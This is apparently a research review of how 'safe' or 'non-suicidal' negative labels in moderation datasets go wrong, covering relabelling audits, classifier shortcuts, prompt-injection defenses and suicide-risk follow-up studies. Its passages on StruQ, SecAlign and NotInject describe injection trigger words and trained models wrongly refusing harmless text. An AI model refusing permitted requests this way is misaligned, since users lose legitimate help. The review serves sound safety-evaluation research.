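*CourtGuard* says that a changed label doesn't mean the original was wrong, and attributes most changes to differences in policy, in what each dataset labels, and in what it was built to test. In ToxicChat, for example, the old and new labels can both be correct because the original labels describe the user's prompt, while the audit judged the chatbot's reply. The auditors marked entries with no reply "safe", however toxic the prompt was, because an empty reply can't help anyone do harm.

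Policies also differ in how much they forbid. The paper includes a version of the MLCommons policy that forbids any advice on health, law or money without a clear disclaimer. A sensible answer about a headache could break this rule without being toxic by any ordinary definition. The policy also forbids encouraging self-harm, so the courteous message would violate it, though the crowdworkers who checked the Robin dataset would probably have passed it.

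Some changes are open to dispute even under the new policy. One HarmBench user asks where to find chop shops (workshops that take stolen cars apart) in Los Angeles. The reply suggests contacting the police and the motor vehicle department, and asking at junkyards and towing companies. All three auditors agreed to change the reply's label from "safe" to "unsafe" because it helps the user find such places. But referring the user to the police is unlikely to help them deal in stolen cars.

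The auditors apparently changed no labels in their sample of 180 items from XSTest, a collection of test prompts, since every system has the same scores on it before and after relabelling. XSTest includes safe prompts written to contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Its writers had a reason for each negative label before they assigned it, which may explain the lack of changes. Or the sample may be easy, since most of the systems scored above 90% on it.

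Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers use to train chatbots, has the widest gap between a label's name and the question annotators answered. For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. They then saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The other was recorded as the preferred, "harmless" reply, even if it was also harmful.

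Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, drew a random 10% of the 42,000 preferred conversations and read them without looking at the alternatives. They judged 43.7% harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. The remaining 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. In one harmful conversation, a user asks how to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, and the chatbot offers to help and recommends buying a slave on the dark web.

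With about 4,200 conversations, sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points either way. The researchers' judgements are a larger source of uncertainty, as they read most conversations only once. When they annotated 400 of them a second time, the category matched for about 70%, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.50. The totals were more stable, with 162 harmful conversations in one round and 170 in the other.

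The crowdworkers were asked which of two replies was worse, and they may have answered correctly every time. But a developer would be wrong to read "harmless" as a description of the preferred reply. Using the preferred replies as the negative class for a harm classifier would train it to classify thousands of harmful conversations as harmless.

The replies that failed to answer would be correct negatives for a harm classifier, but they are poor examples for a chatbot. Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on different parts of the dataset. The version trained only on the helpfulness part refused 0.1% of safe test prompts. The version trained on the whole dataset refused 34% of safe prompts and 61% of unsafe ones, and a fifth of its outputs contained the word "sorry". The researchers think this is probably because so many of the preferred replies are non-answers.

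A label can also be correct for one part of an item but not cover the rest. LAION-2B-en contains about two billion images from the web with their captions. Its creators score each image, but not its caption, from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) and recommend a cut-off of 0.5. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate speech classifier on the captions of 12.8 million items. Of the items that passed the image filter, 0.24% had captions that the classifier scored as likely to be hateful. Some inoffensive pictures had captions describing sexual violence against women.

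That is a low rate, but based on the figures Birhane and colleagues report, the filter passed about 98% of items, including roughly two thirds of all the captions that scored as hateful. No one checked the scores by hand, so the counts depend on the classifier's accuracy.

### Does a wider question explain the errors?

These results suggest that negative labels are rarely wrong about the question they were made to answer, and that judges find more harm when they ask a broader question. The table tests this for negative labels only. The forum rows assume that a dataset labels every post from that forum "non-suicidal".

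| Negative labels | Who judged them again | Share judged harmful | Same question as the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, "non-suicidal" | Five crowdworkers per post | 2.6% | Yes |
| r/ShowerThoughts | One researcher | 0% | Yes |
| r/Anxiety | One researcher | 3.5% | Yes |
| r/depression | One researcher | 24% | Yes |
| FutureAGI's texts, "passed" | Gemini, with samples checked | 1.3% to 1.9% | Mostly |
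| FutureAGI's images, "passed" | Gemini, with samples checked | 12% to 15% | Mostly |
| Eight safety datasets, "safe" | A debate system, then three auditors | At least 4.0% | Often not |
| Helpful and Harmless, preferred reply | Researchers | 43.7% | No |
| LAION, image passed as safe | A hate speech classifier | 0.24% | No |

The rule holds for about half of the rows. The Robin posts and FutureAGI's texts have low error rates when relabelled using the original question, and the Helpful and Harmless replies have a very high error rate when relabelled using a different question. But r/depression and FutureAGI's images have high error rates even though the question stayed the same, and LAION has the second-lowest rate in the table even though its filter doesn't check the captions.

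How common the harm is in the source of the texts is a better predictor of errors in the negative class. Many people write about suicide in r/depression, and the Helpful and Harmless conversations come from people who were trying to get harmful answers. Hateful captions are rare on the web, so a filter that uses only the images will still be right about nearly all captions. A low error rate in a negative class may therefore be due to a harmless source rather than careful labelling. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need to know how common the harm was in the texts before labelling.

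The audits also give some support for trusting negative labels more than positive ones. In all four studies where judges reviewed both classes, they overturned a larger share of the positive labels. In the forum study, they overturned the labels on 14.3% of the r/SuicideWatch posts and 9.0% of the posts from the other three forums combined. If a classifier's main fault is that it flags too much, its developers may do better to reread the positive class first.

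None of the six studies isolated the effect of asking the wider question. Doing so would require judges to answer the original question about a random sample of negative texts, then check the same texts for a longer list of harms. *CourtGuard* comes closest, but it doesn't separate changes due to plain mistakes from those due to the new policy. This experiment could be inexpensive. DiPietro and colleagues paid three cents per judgement, so five opinions on each of 500 negative posts cost them $75. At that rate, asking about 15 harms instead of one would cost about $1,100, though harms such as bad medical advice would need judges with subject knowledge, who charge more.

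## Experiments on what classifiers learn from their negative examples

Even when every negative label is correct, a classifier may learn a distinction that has little to do with harm, because it learns whatever separates its two classes in training. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 messages that encourage suicide and 1,000 recipes. The rule "flag anything about dying" classifies every example correctly, and so does "flag anything that doesn't mention food". Either rule would also flag a news report on suicide prevention. If the developer replaces 200 of the recipes with news reports about suicide, both rules wrongly flag those 200 reports. The classifier can avoid these mistakes by learning how encouraging suicide differs from reporting on it, or by learning to recognise newspaper prose, which also has little to do with harm.

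Negatives that are unlike the harmful texts, such as recipes, leave a wide gap between the two classes, and a classifier can place its decision boundary anywhere in that gap without making a training error. Near-miss negatives narrow the gap. Researchers have tested this by changing the negatives and by running trained classifiers on texts from other sources.

### Negatives from the wrong place

The cleanest of these experiments used no harmful text. Li, Liu and Ng (2010), in *Negative Training Data can be Harmful to Text Classification*, used Reuters news stories and posts from online discussion groups, which come sorted by topic, so there was little doubt about the labels. For Reuters, they made each of ten topics the positive class in turn and took the negative class from one or two other topics. They trained on 70% of these texts and tested on the other 30%. Then they added stories on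 new topics to the test set as extra negatives, in steps, until there were as many unfamiliar negatives as familiar ones.

Two ordinary methods, a support vector machine and a naive Bayes classifier, performed steadily worse as the unfamiliar stories increased. Training a classifier only to separate grain stories from crude oil stories, for example, does not require it to learn how grain stories differ from sugar stories. In the discussion groups, scores fell faster when the new posts came from a different subject area than when they were closely related to the training negatives.

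The method that held up best on Reuters, called CR-SVM, threw away the labelled negatives. It used positive-unlabeled learning, with the test texts as the unlabelled examples. Such a method first has to find some texts in the unlabelled pile that are almost certainly negative, which Li and colleagues call reliable negatives. CR-SVM works as follows:

1. Convert each text into a list of word weights, and average the known positives to get a typical positive.
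2. Measure how similar each known positive is to the typical one. Ignore the least similar 5%, which may be mistakes, and use the lowest remaining similarity as a cut-off.
3. Treat unlabelled texts below the cut-off as probable negatives, and use them to build a typical negative. Every unlabelled text that is closer to the typical negative than to the typical positive becomes a reliable negative.
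4. Train a classifier on the known positives and the reliable negatives. Add any other unlabelled texts that it rejects to the negatives, and repeat until it rejects no more.

As a safeguard, if the final classifier rejects more than 5% of the known positives, the method goes back to the first one.

An older method hides 15% of the known positives, called "spies", in the unlabelled pile and trains a classifier to separate the pile from the remaining positives. The spies should score about the same as any other positives in the pile, so texts that score lower than nearly all the spies become the reliable negatives.

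In both methods, "reliable" means only that a text is unlike the known positives, so it is still a presumed negative. This works well for news topics, because stories about grain share much of their vocabulary. It would work badly for the courteous message, which would become a reliable negative if the known positives were mostly insults. Li and colleagues assume that the positives in training and testing come from the same distribution, but that assumption fails when annotators miss polite harm more often than open abuse.

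CR-SVM also had an advantage over the ordinary methods, because it processed the unfamiliar stories, without their labels, before classifying them. This advantage is realistic, since a news site has plenty of its own unlabelled comments. But it means the experiment is stronger evidence that unlabelled texts from the source being classified can be more useful than labelled negatives from a different source, and weaker evidence against negatives in general. A method that learned from the positives alone did poorly.

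When the test set contained only familiar topics, the ordinary methods did slightly better. With one negative topic from Reuters, the support vector machine had an F1 score of 0.971 and CR-SVM had 0.960. Across four such comparisons, the gap was between 0.005 and 0.021. Li and colleagues report that the gap was not statistically significant and conclude that negative training data is not needed. But the support vector machine beat all three positive-unlabeled methods in all four comparisons, so it probably had a small advantage. Li and colleagues also accept that labelled negatives could be useful in many cases, and suggest combining them with the reliable negatives.

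### Football as a sign of abuse

The same thing happens with real abuse data when researchers collect texts in a way that leaves out ordinary ones. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a popular set of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. To find enough abuse, Waseem and Hovy had searched for terms that often appear alongside it. The search returned many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, but little ordinary talk about football. The words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset therefore include "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In another Twitter dataset, closer to a random sample, nearly all the top words are swear words, slurs or insults.

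Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged about 350 of them (70%) as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 25 (5%) were abusive, so at least 325 of the flags were wrong. This would still happen even if every label in the training set were correct, because the dataset lacked harmless tweets about football.

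The shortcut raises the classifier's score on the original dataset. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words unrelated to abuse, the F1 score fell from 80.5 to 74.7 out of 100. Removing the 17 original search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. A classifier can also use a tweet's author as a shortcut. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. Unless the negative class has enough harmless tweets by the same people, a classifier can do well by recognising their favourite subjects and phrasing.

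Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing classifiers on datasets other than the one they learned from. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored 80.5 on its own dataset but only 53 to 62 on five others. Classifiers trained on two less selective datasets, one of Wikipedia comments and one of tweets, did much better when tested on each other's data. The Wikipedia classifier scored 85.8 on the tweets, compared with 87.3 for a classifier trained on those tweets.

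Selective searching is probably only part of the explanation. About three quarters of the abusive texts in the two less selective datasets contain a known abusive word, compared with 44% in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Swear words are a useful clue on almost any site, so a classifier that relies on them will transfer well even if it is bad at detecting polite abuse.

The harmless texts in a dataset can also cover too few topics. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) found that the benign examples in a set of Wikipedia comments are disproportionately about topics specific to Wikipedia. Removing comments on those topics improved results on other datasets. These comments were presumably good negative examples for a classifier used only on Wikipedia.

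### Adding the missing negatives

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw added harmless text of a kind their training data lacked. They had noticed that early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". In their 127,820 Wikipedia comments, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in their test set, then more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would be right more often than wrong on its training data.

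The researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained such identity terms. For each term, they added enough passages to lower the toxic share of texts containing it to the average for the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments because toxic comments tend to be shorter, and the classifier could have learned to rely on length too. They presumed the passages were non-toxic because published encyclopedia articles are unlikely to be toxic. They labelled 1,000 texts to check this and found that 99.5% were non-toxic.

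Another classifier received 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles instead, to test whether any extra text would help. The researchers tested all the classifiers on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates. They compared each term's false positive rate with the overall rate and added up the differences.

| Training data | Sum of differences in false positive rates | Ranking score on ordinary comments |
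|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 0.960 |
| With 4,620 random passages | 77.72 | 0.957 |
| With 4,620 passages containing identity terms | 52.94 | 0.959 |

The sums in the middle column presumably add up all ten training runs of each version, because a single classifier could not score above about 50 with about 50 terms. If so, the false positive rate for a typical term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the change and 10 afterwards. That is a useful improvement from increasing the dataset by less than 4%, and adding random passages did not produce it. The added passages had little in common with toxic comments except the single word the classifier had been relying on.

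The remedy helps only with shortcuts that someone has noticed. Dixon and colleagues chose their list of identity terms by hand, and it did not include "football". Wiegand and colleagues similarly suggest adding random tweets that contain words such as "announcer" and "sport" to the Waseem and Hovy data, but warn that other misleading words would remain.

### What near-miss negatives cost

Near-miss negatives can also make a model miss more harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares teaching a chatbot when to refuse with and without benign prompts that closely match harmful ones, then tests it on new pairs. The chatbot refuses without a separate filter, but it has to draw the same kind of boundary as a harm classifier.

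Adding the benign prompts cut wrongful refusals from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also cut refusals of harmful prompts from 91.9% to 87.7%. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the chatbot would wrongly refuse about 287 fewer harmless prompts and answer about 42 more harmful ones, which raises the number of harmful prompts answered by about half, from 81 to 123. That exchange is probably worth making for a chatbot that mostly gets questions about homework, but it may not be for one that could give away instructions for a weapon.

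Adding more negatives of the same kind seems to help much less. *MOSAIC* (2026), which trains language models to refuse only selected categories of request, found little further reduction in wrongful refusals once there were as many negative examples as positive ones. The paper attributes this to how little detail each negative example provides. Most examples in a large dataset may also be too easy to shift the classifier's decision boundary. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) had a trained moderation model classify each prompt in the training set of WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, four times. The model classified 85% of the prompts correctly every time. The paper treats prompts that the model got right two or three times as near its decision boundary. A prompt that it always got wrong might also be difficult, or might have the wrong label.

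Near-miss negatives can also replace one shortcut with another. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines two ways of training language models to resist prompt injection. Models trained with the first, StruQ, refused about 70% of harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" or "override", including a software manual that explained how to ignore whitespace. The second, SecAlign, used training pairs that labelled harmless security documents as safe. Its models refused 3% to 7% of ordinary texts containing such words, but 45% to 65% of harmless texts that combined them with security terms.

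According to the paper, SecAlign's models had replaced a rule about single words with a rule about words in a certain context. This explanation is plausible, but the test used only 61 texts, and the two methods differ in more than their benign examples. Oddly, the models did worst on the kind of text that the benign examples were meant to protect. A few such examples may not be enough when most of the security language in the training data comes from attacks.

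Models can learn shortcuts based on the position of text as well as its words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that inserting one word common in attacks raised refusals of harmless requests by 40% to 50%, while inserting comparable ordinary words did not. Position was the strongest shortcut. When a prompt contained two harmless tasks, the trained models often refused the second, in some tests up to 90% of the time, although they handled the same task correctly on its own. Presumably, attacks in the training data tended to follow a legitimate task, with too few harmless second tasks for the models to learn that position alone doesn't indicate an attack.

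### Tests with matched texts

A test set can hide a classifier's shortcuts if its negatives are as easy as those in the training set. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) notes that detectors tested only on attacks and ordinary harmless text can look strong while blocking many realistic requests.

HateCheck, a 2021 test suite for hate speech classifiers, includes harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. Some deny hating a group, and others quote a hateful remark to condemn it. A classifier that relies on slurs or group names will get many of them wrong. XSTest tests chatbots in a similar way, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

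Recent moderation models do well on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its model, Arbiter, flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts (12 prompts). *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0% (10 prompts) for a faster successor. This difference is too small to show that one is better. Both models were trained on WildGuardMix, so training on prompts similar to the test prompts does not fully explain these results.

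Some models still wrongly flag harder negatives. NotInject is a set of harmless prompts containing one, two or three words that are typical of prompt injection. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the share that IBM's Granite model flagged rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three. For Qwen3Guard, another moderation model, it rose from zero to 3.5%. The published percentages imply 113 prompts at each level, so Granite's false positives rose from 2 to 12 and Qwen3Guard's from 0 to 4. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) notes that NotInject's prompts were built around trigger words, so the set could understate false alarms on the more varied prompts that people write.

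ShieldGemma flagged none of the NotInject prompts. But in the *CourtGuard* audit, a ShieldGemma model rated most of the sampled BeaverTails pairs as safe, although nearly all of those pairs had "unsafe" labels. A model that rarely flags anything will do well on any test of only harmless texts, which is why HateCheck and XSTest also include harmful ones.

### Tests with only harmful texts

A test made up entirely of harmful texts can't measure how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless ones. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small language model, on about 185,600 posts from r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers, which is 80% of their Reddit dataset. The model missed 3.3% of the "suicide" posts in held-out data from the same forums. It missed 11.5%, or about 185, of the 1,605 posts in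 DeepSuiMind, all of which express suicidal thoughts only indirectly.

This could mean that BERT had learned to rely on explicit statements, as Song and colleagues suggest. But the two sets also differ in other ways. Language models generated the DeepSuiMind posts, which average 420 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 168 for the Reddit posts. BERT processed at most 256 tokens of each post, so its input left out the end of many longer posts.

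BERT caught 88.5% of the indirect posts, but this is not strong evidence that it was detecting suicide risk, because their length and seriousness alone set them apart from most of r/teenagers. Testing this would have required equally long and unhappy posts by people who were not suicidal, and DeepSuiMind has none.

With no negatives in the test, a program that flags everything gets a perfect score. Song and colleagues' results with GPT-5 nearly demonstrate this. When they told it to answer "suicide" whenever it was in doubt, it caught 99.0% of the DeepSuiMind posts, compared with 51.7% when they asked for a balanced professional judgement. Its scores on Reddit imply that, with the "in doubt" instructions, it also flagged about 82% of the posts from r/teenagers.

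Their own system is more discriminating. BERT classifies the short posts it is confident about and passes the rest to a second stage, where several classifiers or language models vote. One version flagged 99.4% of the DeepSuiMind posts and only about 2% of those from r/teenagers. But BERT had already classified 87% of the r/teenagers posts in the first stage, so the voting stage judged only 1,535 negatives, along with every DeepSuiMind post.

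The scores of some second-stage classifiers give a hint about what BERT had learned. Their only input is a few facts that a language model extracts from each post, such as whether the writer has a plan, says goodbye or is speaking metaphorically. On the Reddit posts that were easy for BERT, the best of these classifiers had F1 scores of about 91%, compared with BERT's 98.6%. On DeepSuiMind, they scored above 99%, compared with BERT's 93.9%. These results would be expected if part of BERT's score on Reddit came from recognising the forum, since the extracted facts contain little about topic or style. The simpler classifiers may also just flag posts more readily, which cannot lower their scores on DeepSuiMind.

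### When another dataset draws the line elsewhere

Testing on another dataset's negatives avoids this problem, but the two datasets may define harm differently. *Beyond Linear Probes* used WildGuardMix to train small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of the text. It then tested three kinds of these classifiers on ToxicChat and on OpenAI's moderation data. They flagged 8% to 12.5% of the prompts labelled harmless in ToxicChat and 32% to 34% of those in OpenAI's data.

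The paper attributes most of the resulting low precision to different standards for what counts as harmful. Its examples include the love story, the request for other users' prompts, a request for bikini wallpapers, and a request for a profanity-filled paragraph against drinking before skydiving. But the researchers picked these examples by hand and did not relabel the flagged texts to see how many were harmful by WildGuardMix's standard.

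Much of the low precision on ToxicChat has a simpler explanation, which is that only 7% of the prompts are toxic. The best classifier caught 82% of the toxic prompts and flagged 8% of the others, yet only 44% of its flags matched a toxic label. If 31% of the prompts were toxic, as in OpenAI's data, the same error rates would give a precision of about 82%. This explanation doesn't work for OpenAI's data, where the classifiers flagged about a third of the harmless texts. They either made many mistakes there or applied a different standard.

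The same study shows how much a classifier gains from learning the standard used to label a dataset. On WildGuardMix's test set, the simplest classifier, with 5,377 parameters, had an F1 score of 86.9. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model with eight billion parameters, scored 76.9. Llama Guard 3 was trained on other data, so its lower score may reflect a different definition of harm rather than a worse one.

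### Judging a prompt by its picture

A toxicity classifier can pass many prompts that human raters do not consider safe. In Quaye, Parrish and colleagues' *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), members of the public tried to get image generators to produce harmful pictures from prompts that looked innocent. One prompt asked for kittens sleeping with red paint on their stomachs. Perspective, at its usual threshold of 0.7, passed 99.74% of the roughly 1,500 submitted prompts. For 47.8% of the prompts, Perspective passed the prompt but human raters did not consider it safe.

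This does not show that Perspective misses half of all harmful text, because the participants were looking for prompts that would get past a filter, and one of them submitted more than a third of the entries. Perspective was also built to detect comments that are rude or likely to drive people away. A request for a picture of kittens is neither, so Perspective's low scores were probably right for that purpose.

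The raters also saw more than the prompt. Five professionals judged each entry, rating the picture first and then the prompt. The picture stayed on the page while they rated the prompt, blurred unless they chose to reveal it. A prompt counted as unsafe if fewer than three of the five called it safe, so "unsure" had the same effect as "unsafe". On entries with known answers, the raters were right 92% of the time about pictures but only 82% about prompts.

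The picture may have influenced the raters' view of the prompt. Based on the published percentages, the prompt counted as unsafe in about 56% of the entries with an unsafe picture and 29% of those with a safe one. Prompts with a harmful purpose are also more likely to produce harmful pictures, so seeing the picture does not explain the whole difference. Quaye and colleagues think the raters recognised the intent behind the wording, but they did not have anyone rate the prompts without the pictures, which would have separated the two effects.

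They also compared the raters' judgments with the outputs of two other text filters: a set of Google's own classifiers, and an open-source classifier trained on Reddit posts to detect content unsuitable for work.

| Filter | Prompts passed | Passed, but not safe according to raters | Flagged, but safe according to raters | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 99.7% | 47.8% | 0.0% | 52% |
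| Google's classifiers | 77% | 32.8% | 8.6% | 59% |
| Reddit classifier | 46% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 56% |

All percentages are shares of the submitted prompts. A filter that passed everything would agree with the raters 52% of the time, and none of the three filters did much better. The Reddit classifier missed the fewest unsafe prompts but flagged nearly half of the prompts that the raters considered safe. Stricter filtering caught more of the disguised requests but was not much better at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

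## What happened after a text or person was judged not suicidal

A "non-suicidal" label can be compared with what the text's author did next, as well as with a second judgement from relabelling. Few datasets allow this, because their creators collect posts without following up with the people who wrote them. But one group of researchers has worked backwards from people's first posts in r/SuicideWatch, and psychiatrists have decades of records on who reported suicidal thoughts and who later died by suicide.

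### Before the first post in r/SuicideWatch

*Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 "case" users, who had posted in r/SuicideWatch at least once, with 500 "control" users, who had never taken part in a mental health forum. The case users wrote an average of 10.07 posts elsewhere on Reddit before their first r/SuicideWatch post, the last of them about 1.5 days before it.

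Two psychologists on the team read the posting histories of 150 case users. Of the users' first posts in r/SuicideWatch, 84% openly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an acute personal crisis. The psychologists found no explicit suicidal content in the earlier posts of 87% of the users, and only vague or indirect distress in those of the other 13%.

Shimgekar and colleagues labelled all the earlier posts positive because they wanted to predict the disclosure that followed. If they had labelled by forum, as in the Kaggle dataset, they would have marked these roughly 5,000 posts "non-suicide", even those written the day before the disclosure.

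The label "non-suicidal" is correct for the text of nearly all of these posts but doubtful for the people who wrote them. Many of these people probably already had suicidal thoughts a day or two before they wrote about them, although nobody asked them whether they did. An author's crisis two days later doesn't make a post about a video game dangerous to its readers.

Forum rules may partly explain why the earlier posts contain so little. Shimgekar and colleagues note that r/SuicideWatch invites people to describe their own experiences, while moderators of forums such as r/depression filter out explicit suicidal disclosures. Moderators miss some, as Aladağ and colleagues found when they checked r/depression. Many people also keep suicidal thoughts to themselves. Shimgekar and colleagues cite a meta-analysis estimating that only 46.3% of people who have such thoughts disclose them.

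A language model trained on users' own earlier posts distinguished case users from controls with 84% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 90% when the researchers added posts by the ten most central people in each user's network of contacts, but fell to 71% when they also added all the comments that users wrote and received.

The choice of controls may have made this task easier. Case users could have posted in forums about depression or anxiety, but control users by definition had not, so the model may partly have recognised people who use such forums. This probably doesn't fully explain the 84%, because mental health and life struggles made up 15.5% of the topics in case users' own posts and 13.7% in controls'. It is a bigger concern for the 90%, because the same topic made up 23.7% of posts by case users' contacts and only 11.8% of posts by controls' contacts.

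Half of the users in the experiment were cases, a far larger share than on Reddit. The published precision and recall imply that the model using only people's own posts wrongly flagged about 16% of controls. If 100 of every 100,000 users were about to post in r/SuicideWatch, the model would catch 85 of them and wrongly flag about 16,000 others.

We also can't tell from the study how many "non-suicidal" posts come from people who are about to disclose suicidal thoughts, because it started with people who did. We can estimate a rough upper limit from its source archive, which covers April 2019. Reddit users wrote 18.3 million posts that month, 10,037 of them in r/SuicideWatch. Even if a different person wrote each of those 10,037 and had first written ten posts elsewhere, the earlier posts would be about 0.5% of the total. The share could be higher in a forum for teenagers. Because the data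 cover only one month, someone who had already posted in r/SuicideWatch in March could also look like a newcomer.

Posting in r/SuicideWatch doesn't show that a person is suicidal either. About one in six of the first posts that the psychologists read contained no explicit disclosure. The psychiatrist who labelled 516 r/SuicideWatch posts for *Beyond the Flag* found no clear sign of personal risk in 127 of them (25%). The researchers had deliberately looked for posts at different levels of severity, so this isn't an estimate for the whole forum.

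### When people report no suicidal thoughts

Clinical studies have a more definite outcome. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies of about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. They treated reported suicidal thoughts as a test for later suicide and calculated two measures of its accuracy:

- Sensitivity is the share of people who died by suicide who had reported suicidal thoughts. It was 41% overall, 46% among psychiatric patients and 22% in other groups, such as primary care patients and soldiers.
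- Specificity is the share of everyone else who had not reported such thoughts. It was 86% overall, 81% among psychiatric patients and 96% in other groups.

About six in ten people who died by suicide had therefore not reported suicidal thoughts when assessed. But this doesn't mean that most people who report none are in danger. The table applies the pooled figures to 100,000 people in each setting, with assumed suicide rates of 0.05% in the non-psychiatric group and 1.65% in the psychiatric group. These rates were chosen because they reproduce McHugh and colleagues' finding that, among people who reported suicidal thoughts, 0.3% in the non-psychiatric group and 3.9% in the psychiatric group later died by suicide.

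| | Non-psychiatric group | Psychiatric patients |
|---|---|---|
| Reported thoughts, died by suicide | 11 | 760 |
| Reported none, died by suicide | 39 | 890 |
| Reported thoughts, did not die by suicide | 4,000 | 18,690 |
| Reported none, did not die by suicide | 95,950 | 79,660 |
| Risk for those who reported thoughts | 0.27% | 3.9% |
| Risk for those who reported none | 0.04% | 1.1% |

In the non-psychiatric group, 39 of the 50 suicides are among people who reported no suicidal thoughts. But nearly 96,000 people reported none, so their suicide rate is only about 41 in 100,000. Their risk is low mainly because suicide is rare in the whole group, at 50 in 100,000, and reporting no suicidal thoughts lowers it only slightly.

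People who give the same answer about suicidal thoughts can have very different levels of risk. A psychiatric patient who reports no suicidal thoughts has a suicide risk of about 1.1%, four times that of someone in the non-psychiatric group who does report them. The comparison is approximate because the studies followed people for different lengths of time. Their sensitivities also varied widely, from 0% to 97%.

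McHugh and colleagues point out that suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly, while many of the studies followed people for years. Some of those who died had probably answered truthfully and developed suicidal thoughts later. Their cases differ from hidden positives in a training set, whose labels were wrong from the start.

### Denied, or never asked

Some people without reported suicidal thoughts may not have denied having them. McHugh and colleagues say most of the studies were unclear about how they established whether someone had suicidal thoughts. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, a 2025 review of Swedish hospital and specialist records, found notes of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the last two years of life for only 24% of people who died by suicide. About a third had seen a doctor in this part of the health service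 during their last month, but most had no assessment of suicide risk, so an empty record of this kind is a presumed negative.

The gap also appears in young people's records. *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults*, a 2024 Swedish study, found that about nine in ten of those who died by suicide had been in contact with health services in the previous two years. Staff had noted suicidal thoughts for 21% of the children and 31% of the young adults.

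*Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure*, a 2025 study of more than 23,000 visits to a children's hospital, found 74 instances in which a patient reported a suicide attempt and later denied ever having made one. These patients were also more likely to deny recent suicidal thoughts. The study could detect a false denial only if the patient had told the truth on an earlier visit, so 74 is a minimum.

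*Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, a 2025 article on a proposed diagnosis that puts less weight on reported suicidal thoughts, gives a much higher figure for denial, stating that up to 75% of people who die by suicide had explicitly denied suicidal intent. That is the top of a range taken from other research, so it shouldn't be read as a typical rate.

Newer studies broadly agree with McHugh and colleagues. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk*, published in 2025, followed 19,653 young emergency patients after staff asked them standard screening questions. Of these patients, 8.1% screened positive, and 11% of those who screened positive later attempted suicide. They accounted for 37% of all the patients who made an attempt. These figures imply that about one patient in 40 attempted suicide overall, and about one in 60 of those who screened negative. An algorithm that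 flagged the same number of patients identified 51% of those who made an attempt, so the patients' records contained information missing from their answers.

Reports of suicidal thoughts can also be too common to identify the few people who will die by suicide. In *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, Hayward, Johnston and colleagues (2025) studied 1,000 referrals to psychiatric services in Scotland. Suicidal thoughts were present in 76.4% of emergency cases and 33.4% of the others, and were very weakly associated with suicide.

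None of these rates can be applied directly to social media posts. A clinician can ask about suicidal thoughts and follow up, but someone posting about football has not been asked anything, so a post without suicidal content is probably weaker evidence that its author is not suicidal than a "no" in an interview. Most studies of posts also try to detect suicidal thoughts, which are far more common than suicide, so a classifier could detect them well and still predict deaths poorly.

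### What chatbot detectors miss

Chatbot companies use self-harm detectors to decide when to show users crisis resources, so a user may not see those resources if the detector misses a message. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. Ash itself can respond to signs of risk, and a separate classifier screens for suicidal thoughts and self-injury.

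The researchers had a language model judge each conversation four times, and it flagged 800 as possibly containing risk. The classifier had flagged 456 of these. Clinical psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80.

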